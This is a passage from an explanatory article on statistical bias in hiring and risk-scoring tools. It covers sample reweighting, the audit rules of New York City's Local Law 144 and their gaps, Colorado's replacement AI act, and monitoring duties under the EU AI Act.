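Hosseininasab and Shugan showed this by damaging existing datasets. They deleted most cases of one outcome, more in some regions of the data than in others, and trained models with several standard methods for handling rare outcomes. They then compared test sets drawn from the damaged data with undamaged ones. The damaged test sets favoured models that had overfitted to the surviving cases, learning the pattern of what was recorded, and penalised models that worked better for the whole population. In regions that had lost few cases, models trained on damaged data without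 correction even beat models trained on the full data, but they did much worse elsewhere.

Hosseininasab and Shugan damaged the data themselves, so the experiment shows what can go wrong but not how often real records are damaged this way. Their remedy trains separate models on different parts of the data and combines them. It worked best when cases were lost unevenly, but existing methods did better when cases were lost evenly.

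### Choosing a sample and reweighting it

As with the police face searches, a balanced sample is better for comparing error rates between groups, and a sample with real proportions is better for predicting how many people a system will flag or how often it will be wrong in use. Neither sample will show that a group is missing altogether. A sample balanced by sex may contain no women over 80, and a random sample of records will omit anyone missing from the records. Finding these gaps requires an outside source, such as a census or a new survey.

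An evaluator can often get both precise comparisons and realistic forecasts from a balanced sample by reweighting it. Each person receives this weight:

weight = share in the real population ÷ share in the test set

In the income example, high earners are half of the women in the balanced sample but 10% of women in reality, so each gets a weight of 0.1 ÷ 0.5 = 0.2. Each low-earning woman gets 0.9 ÷ 0.5 = 1.8. The weighted share of women flagged is

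(0.2 × 65% + 1.8 × 8%) ÷ 2 = 13.7%

which matches the figure for real proportions. Doing the same for men gives 30.9% and restores the flagging gap of 17.2 points, with no need for a second test. The result is reliable only if the people in each category resemble those the system will meet.

Reweighting works much less well in the other direction, because a larger weight adds no information. StrategyQA yielded only 183 place names, so Brazil's 4% is about seven mentions. Counting those questions more heavily would make the benchmark less American, but with seven questions, one lucky guess would raise a model's score on Brazil by 14 points. Reweighting cannot help at all if a country is absent. Weights based on group sizes also cannot fix wrong labels. They would change how much the rejected older applicants count, but would still treat their rejections as correct.

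The bankruptcy records present a different difficulty. If the evaluator knows that only one in ten small failures was recorded, she can give each a weight of ten, and Model P's score falls to the correct 26%. Hosseininasab and Shugan express the general relation in terms of odds:

recorded odds of failure = true odds × (chance of recording a failure ÷ chance of recording a survivor)

For small firms, the true odds of failure are 200 to 800, but the recorded odds are 20 to 800, one tenth as high. If the last factor were the same for every kind of firm, one constant would correct all the odds. When it varies, the evaluator needs a separate value for each kind, and Hosseininasab and Shugan prove that the evaluator cannot get it from the records alone. The records would show the same 20 failures and 800 survivors whether a fifth of small firms fail and most failures go unrecorded, or few fail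 and every failure is recorded.

Only information from outside the records can settle this. Hosseininasab and Shugan suggest collecting new labels where losses are suspected, using data from another source, following up cases with late outcomes, or auditing how the data were collected. For the bankruptcy model, this could mean tracing a random sample of the small firms that disappeared.

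## New York City's hiring audit law, compared with the rules in Colorado and the European Union

New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from screening job applicants with software that has not been audited within the past year. Colorado adopted yearly assessments in 2024 and abandoned them in 2026. The European Union will require a new assessment when a developer substantially modifies a system. None of these laws requires a review when the population changes, although such changes are a common source of emergent bias.

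### What the New York law requires

The city passed the law in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023. It covers hiring and promotion tools if the employer relies on their output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule human judgement. Before using such a tool, the employer must get an independent audit, publish a summary of the audit on its website and give applicants ten business days' notice.

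The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out the calculation. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants whom the tool moves forward. The impact ratio compares this with the highest rate of any group:

impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

The auditor calculates ratios for the two sexes, for seven racial and ethnic categories and for the 14 combinations of sex and race. In the department's own example, a tool selects 215 of 412 white men, the highest rate of any combination, and 95 of 226 Black men. The impact ratio for Black men is

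(95 ÷ 226) ÷ (215 ÷ 412) = 0.806

A ratio of 1 would mean demographic parity with white men. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) compares such results with the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb under which US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of a discriminatory effect. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws would still apply.

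Selection rates, like the flagging rates in the hospital example, cannot show whether the tool overlooks a larger share of qualified applicants in one group than in another. The law also does not cover age, so an audit would not have revealed the preference for younger applicants in the résumé experiment.

Many tools score applicants instead of selecting them. For these tools, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample, even if the employer interviews only the top tenth. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply, and 260 men and 240 women score above the median. The impact ratio for women is 240 ÷ 260 = 0.92. If the top 100 consists of 70 men and 30 women, the impact ratio for interviews is 30 ÷ 70 = 0.43, but the audit need not report it.

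### How the data rules can hide a disparity

An auditor may leave out the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. In the department's example, the only ratio below 0.8 is 0.789, for Native American women, who were 17 of the 2,571 applicants. The tool selected seven of them. Selecting one more would have raised the ratio to 0.90, so there is a good statistical reason not to rely on the 0.789 figure.

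But a percentage is a poor way to decide which groups are too small to need a ratio. If 50,000 people apply, a group of 900 falls below 2%. The auditor could omit its ratio even if the tool selected 30% of that group and 50% of the group with the highest selection rate, a difference far too large to be chance. In the department's second example, which has 168 applicants, the auditor must report a ratio for just four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men. The rules partly address this by requiring the summary to give an omitted group's size and selection rate, from which a reader can calculate the ratio.

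Audits normally use historical data, meaning records of the tool's actual use, and these may come from several employers. An employer that already uses the tool can rely on a pooled audit if it has contributed its own records. The table shows an invented case:

| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| This employer | 250 of 500 | 150 of 500 | 0.60 |
| Other employers | 2,250 of 4,500 | 2,250 of 4,500 | 1.00 |
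| Published audit | 2,500 of 5,000 | 2,400 of 5,000 | 0.96 |

Pooling can also create a disparity that exists at no employer. Suppose one employer selects 60% of its male applicants and 60% of its female applicants, and another selects 20% of each. If 800 men and 200 women apply to the first, and 200 men and 800 women apply to the second, the pooled selection rate for women is 0.54 times the rate for men. Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of an employer's own data an audit contained. Audits of HireVue's hiring tools posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington appeared to share some results.

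If there are too few historical records for a statistically significant audit, the auditor may use test data, which can be artificial. The summary must explain why test data were used and where they came from. About 16% of the audit reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected used test data, and some of these took applicants' scores from a random number generator. Random scores put about half of every group above the median, so every ratio is close to 1. If the real tool put 60% of men and 40% of women above the median, the true ratio would be 0.67.

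The calculation excludes people whose race or sex is unknown, though the summary must include their number. The department's example has 250 such people. Suppose 50 of them were Black men and the tool selected 15 of those 50. The selection rate for Black men would fall to 110 out of 276, and their impact ratio would fall from 0.81 to 0.76, below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8.

Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far missing information could move each result. If all the unknown applicants belonged to one group, its true selection rate would lie between these limits:

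- lowest: selected ÷ (known applicants + unknown applicants)
- highest: (selected + unknown applicants) ÷ (known applicants + unknown applicants)

For Black men in the department's example, the limits are 20% and 72%, which give impact ratios of 0.38 and 1.39. Under this assumption, which the researchers acknowledge is extreme, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 in the published audits that reported how many people were missing. The figure fell to 28% when they instead assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones. Missing information affected 83% of audits, and in several of them the unknown applicants far outnumbered the known ones.

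Auditors could narrow these limits by publishing the selection rate among applicants whose race or sex is unknown, which the law does not require. If the tool selected 45% of them, for example, they could not all be rejected Black men.

### Few audits and weak enforcement

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students check 391 employers for the documents the law requires. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. An employer without these documents has not necessarily broken the law, because it may not use such a tool or may have decided that the law does not cover its tool. If two employers use identical software but only one gives the software's score more weight than any other factor, only that employer needs an audit. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders cannot tell whether an employer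 without the documents is breaking the law.

The published audits may also make hiring tools look fairer than they are. An employer that finds a low impact ratio may prefer to keep it private, because publishing it could lead to a discrimination case. The penalty for not publishing is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for one continuing violation, and losing a case could cost much more. In the 13 different audit reports that Wright and colleagues examined, 96% of the impact ratios were above 0.8.

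Gerchick and colleagues later found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering July 2023 to early November 2024. In 53% of these audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. The two findings are compatible because an audit that covers every category reports 23 ratios, and a single low ratio is enough to place it in the 53%. The low ratios appeared only when auditors compared racial groups or combinations of race and sex, not when they compared women with men overall.

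Many employers may also have missed the yearly deadline. The researchers found a 2024 follow-up to only 13 of 25 audit reports from 2023. Some employers posted the new report at the old web address, which erased the earlier one. Reports often lacked a version number, so readers could not tell whether a change in the ratios came from new software or from different applicants.

The New York State Comptroller published the most critical official review of the law's enforcement in December 2025. According to the law firm DLA Piper's summary, *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective". The city relied on complaints to enforce the law, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to its 311 hotline about hiring tools never reached the right department. City staff had reviewed 32 companies and found one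 problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including that it improve how it handles complaints.

*Auditing Work* (2024), based on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners, had already concluded that the law failed to create an effective system of audits. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how such tools affect employees, which could provide evidence missing from the published ratios.

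### Colorado replaces assessments with notices

Colorado's 2024 act went further than New York's law by covering other important decisions besides hiring and by requiring a new assessment when the software changed substantially. *Fairness Drift* summarises the act as requiring an impact assessment when an organisation began using a system, every year after that, and within 90 days of a substantial modification.

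Colorado's original AI Act was due to take effect in February 2026, but the state moved the date to 30 June, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. On 14 May the governor signed a replacement, which applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. Critics had argued that the original duties would stifle innovation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. The new act drops the assessments that the original required every year and after modifications.

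The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, relies mainly on informing people. An organisation must tell them that it uses an automated system in decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, loans or insurance. If the decision goes against someone, the organisation has 30 days to explain the system's role. That person can then ask to correct inaccurate data and have a human reconsider the decision, as far as this is commercially reasonable.

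These rights can correct a mistake about one person, but they are unlikely to reveal a gap between groups. If a tool selects 50% of men and 35% of women, a rejected woman learns why the tool rejected her but doesn't learn how often it rejected others. A human reviewer who sees only her case can't see the pattern either. Other Colorado laws still prohibit discrimination, so employers have some reason to test their tools voluntarily.

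The act has one useful safeguard against unannounced changes like those that affected Perspective's users. A developer must notify its customers of any update likely to materially affect the system's output or performance. Developers must also keep version identifiers and lists of changes for at least three years, which an investigator could use to compare selection rates before and after an update. But if the applicants change and the software doesn't, the developer has no update to report.

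Several of the systems discussed earlier, such as a website's abuse classifier or a hospital's surgical risk model, would also have mostly fallen outside the act. It excludes content moderation, and it exempts most health care providers except when they make employment decisions.

### Monitoring under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act combines assessment before release with monitoring afterwards. Its strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, which include those used in hiring, education and credit. If somebody substantially modifies such a system, Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment to check that it meets the Act's requirements.

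Article 72 comes closer to addressing emergent bias. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72*, an official online version of the text, requires the company that provides a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. The company must follow a written monitoring plan and use the data to evaluate whether the system still meets the Act's requirements. In principle, the company could then notice if a hiring tool began to reject more women because the mix of women applying had changed.

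How well this works will depend on the plan. As *Fairness Drift* points out, the Act does not specify what should trigger a review. The provider is also responsible for the monitoring and may combine data from many customers, which can hide a disparity at one of them, just as a pooled audit can in New York. Police and other law enforcement authorities do not have to supply sensitive operational data, so a provider may know least about some of the most serious uses.

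The EU AI Act deals with feedback loops separately, in Article 15. If a high-risk system continues to learn after release, its developers must reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs will influence its later inputs. This rule would apply to a hiring tool that keeps learning from the careers of people it helped select. It would not help when a fixed model is used on a new population, since that model has stopped learning.

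None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The National Law Review reports that the start date for stand-alone systems, including hiring tools, has moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For systems built into products, the duties start on 2 August 2028, according to the leasing industry association Leaseurope. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the change, attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities. The European Commission must publish a template for monitoring plans by 2 September 2027, three months before the first companies need one.

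The same regulation may make the monitoring more informative. The original Act let providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as race, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The amendment extends this permission to organisations that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of other AI systems. An employer could then check its own results instead of relying on the provider's average. It may still lack the data to do so, because applicants may decline to state their race.

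| | What triggers a formal review | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| New York City | A year since the last audit | Enforced since July 2023 |
| Colorado, 2024 act | First use, each year, and substantial modification | Planned for 30 June 2026, then replaced |
| Colorado, 2026 act | Nothing; developers report material updates | 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Substantial modification; monitoring has no set trigger | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 in products |

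### Should reviews follow the calendar or the population?

Liu's main criticism in *Fairness Drift* is that these laws tie reviews to the calendar or to software changes, when fairness can change for other reasons. Changes in house prices altered the fairness of Cook County's assessments between updates. In hiring, an employer might start to recruit from different colleges, or a recession might bring in applicants with unfamiliar careers. A tool that passed its audit in January could treat the new applicants badly from February, and the employer could rely on the old audit for another 11 months.

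The next audit might still miss the problem, because the rules limit the age of the audit but not the age of its data. In one of the department's examples, an employer may use records from three years. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply each year. The tool selects 50% of the men every year, but it selects 50% of the women in the first two years and 35% in the third. The impact ratio for women is 0.70 in the third year but 0.90 (45% ÷ 50%) over all three years. Some of the 2024 audits that Gerchick and colleagues examined appeared to use data from the same period as the 2023 audits, and so could not have detected any later change.

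A fixed date nevertheless has advantages. An audit once a year costs less than continuous checks, and employers can plan for it. It is also easy to enforce, because anybody can tell from the date on a published audit whether it has expired. Gerchick and colleagues were able to look for missing renewals without access to any employer's records. If the rule instead required an audit whenever the applicants changed, the employer would be the first to know of the change, and possibly the only one. New York already lets employers judge whether the law covers them, which has made violations hard to prove. Letting them judge when an audit is due would probably add to the problem.

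Another difficulty is that chance alone could trigger an audit if a city required one whenever one sex's monthly selection rate fell below 80% of the other's. An employer with 50 male and 50 female applicants a month, and a tool that selects half of each on average, would trigger an audit about one month in four. With 5,000 of each, it would almost never trigger one by chance. Such a rule is therefore practical for large employers and for vendors that can examine each customer's results separately, but not for small firms.

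Such a trigger would also respond to changes the tool did not cause, such as a rise in the share of qualified applicants in one group, so it should start an investigation and not count as proof of discrimination.

As critics say, a yearly audit can miss emergent bias, but we cannot tell from the published audits how often this happens in hiring. Dropping fixed dates would remove the part of New York's law that outsiders can check most easily. A better first step would be to keep the yearly deadline and require separate results for the latest year and for each employer with enough applicants. Large employers could add a monthly check of selection rates.
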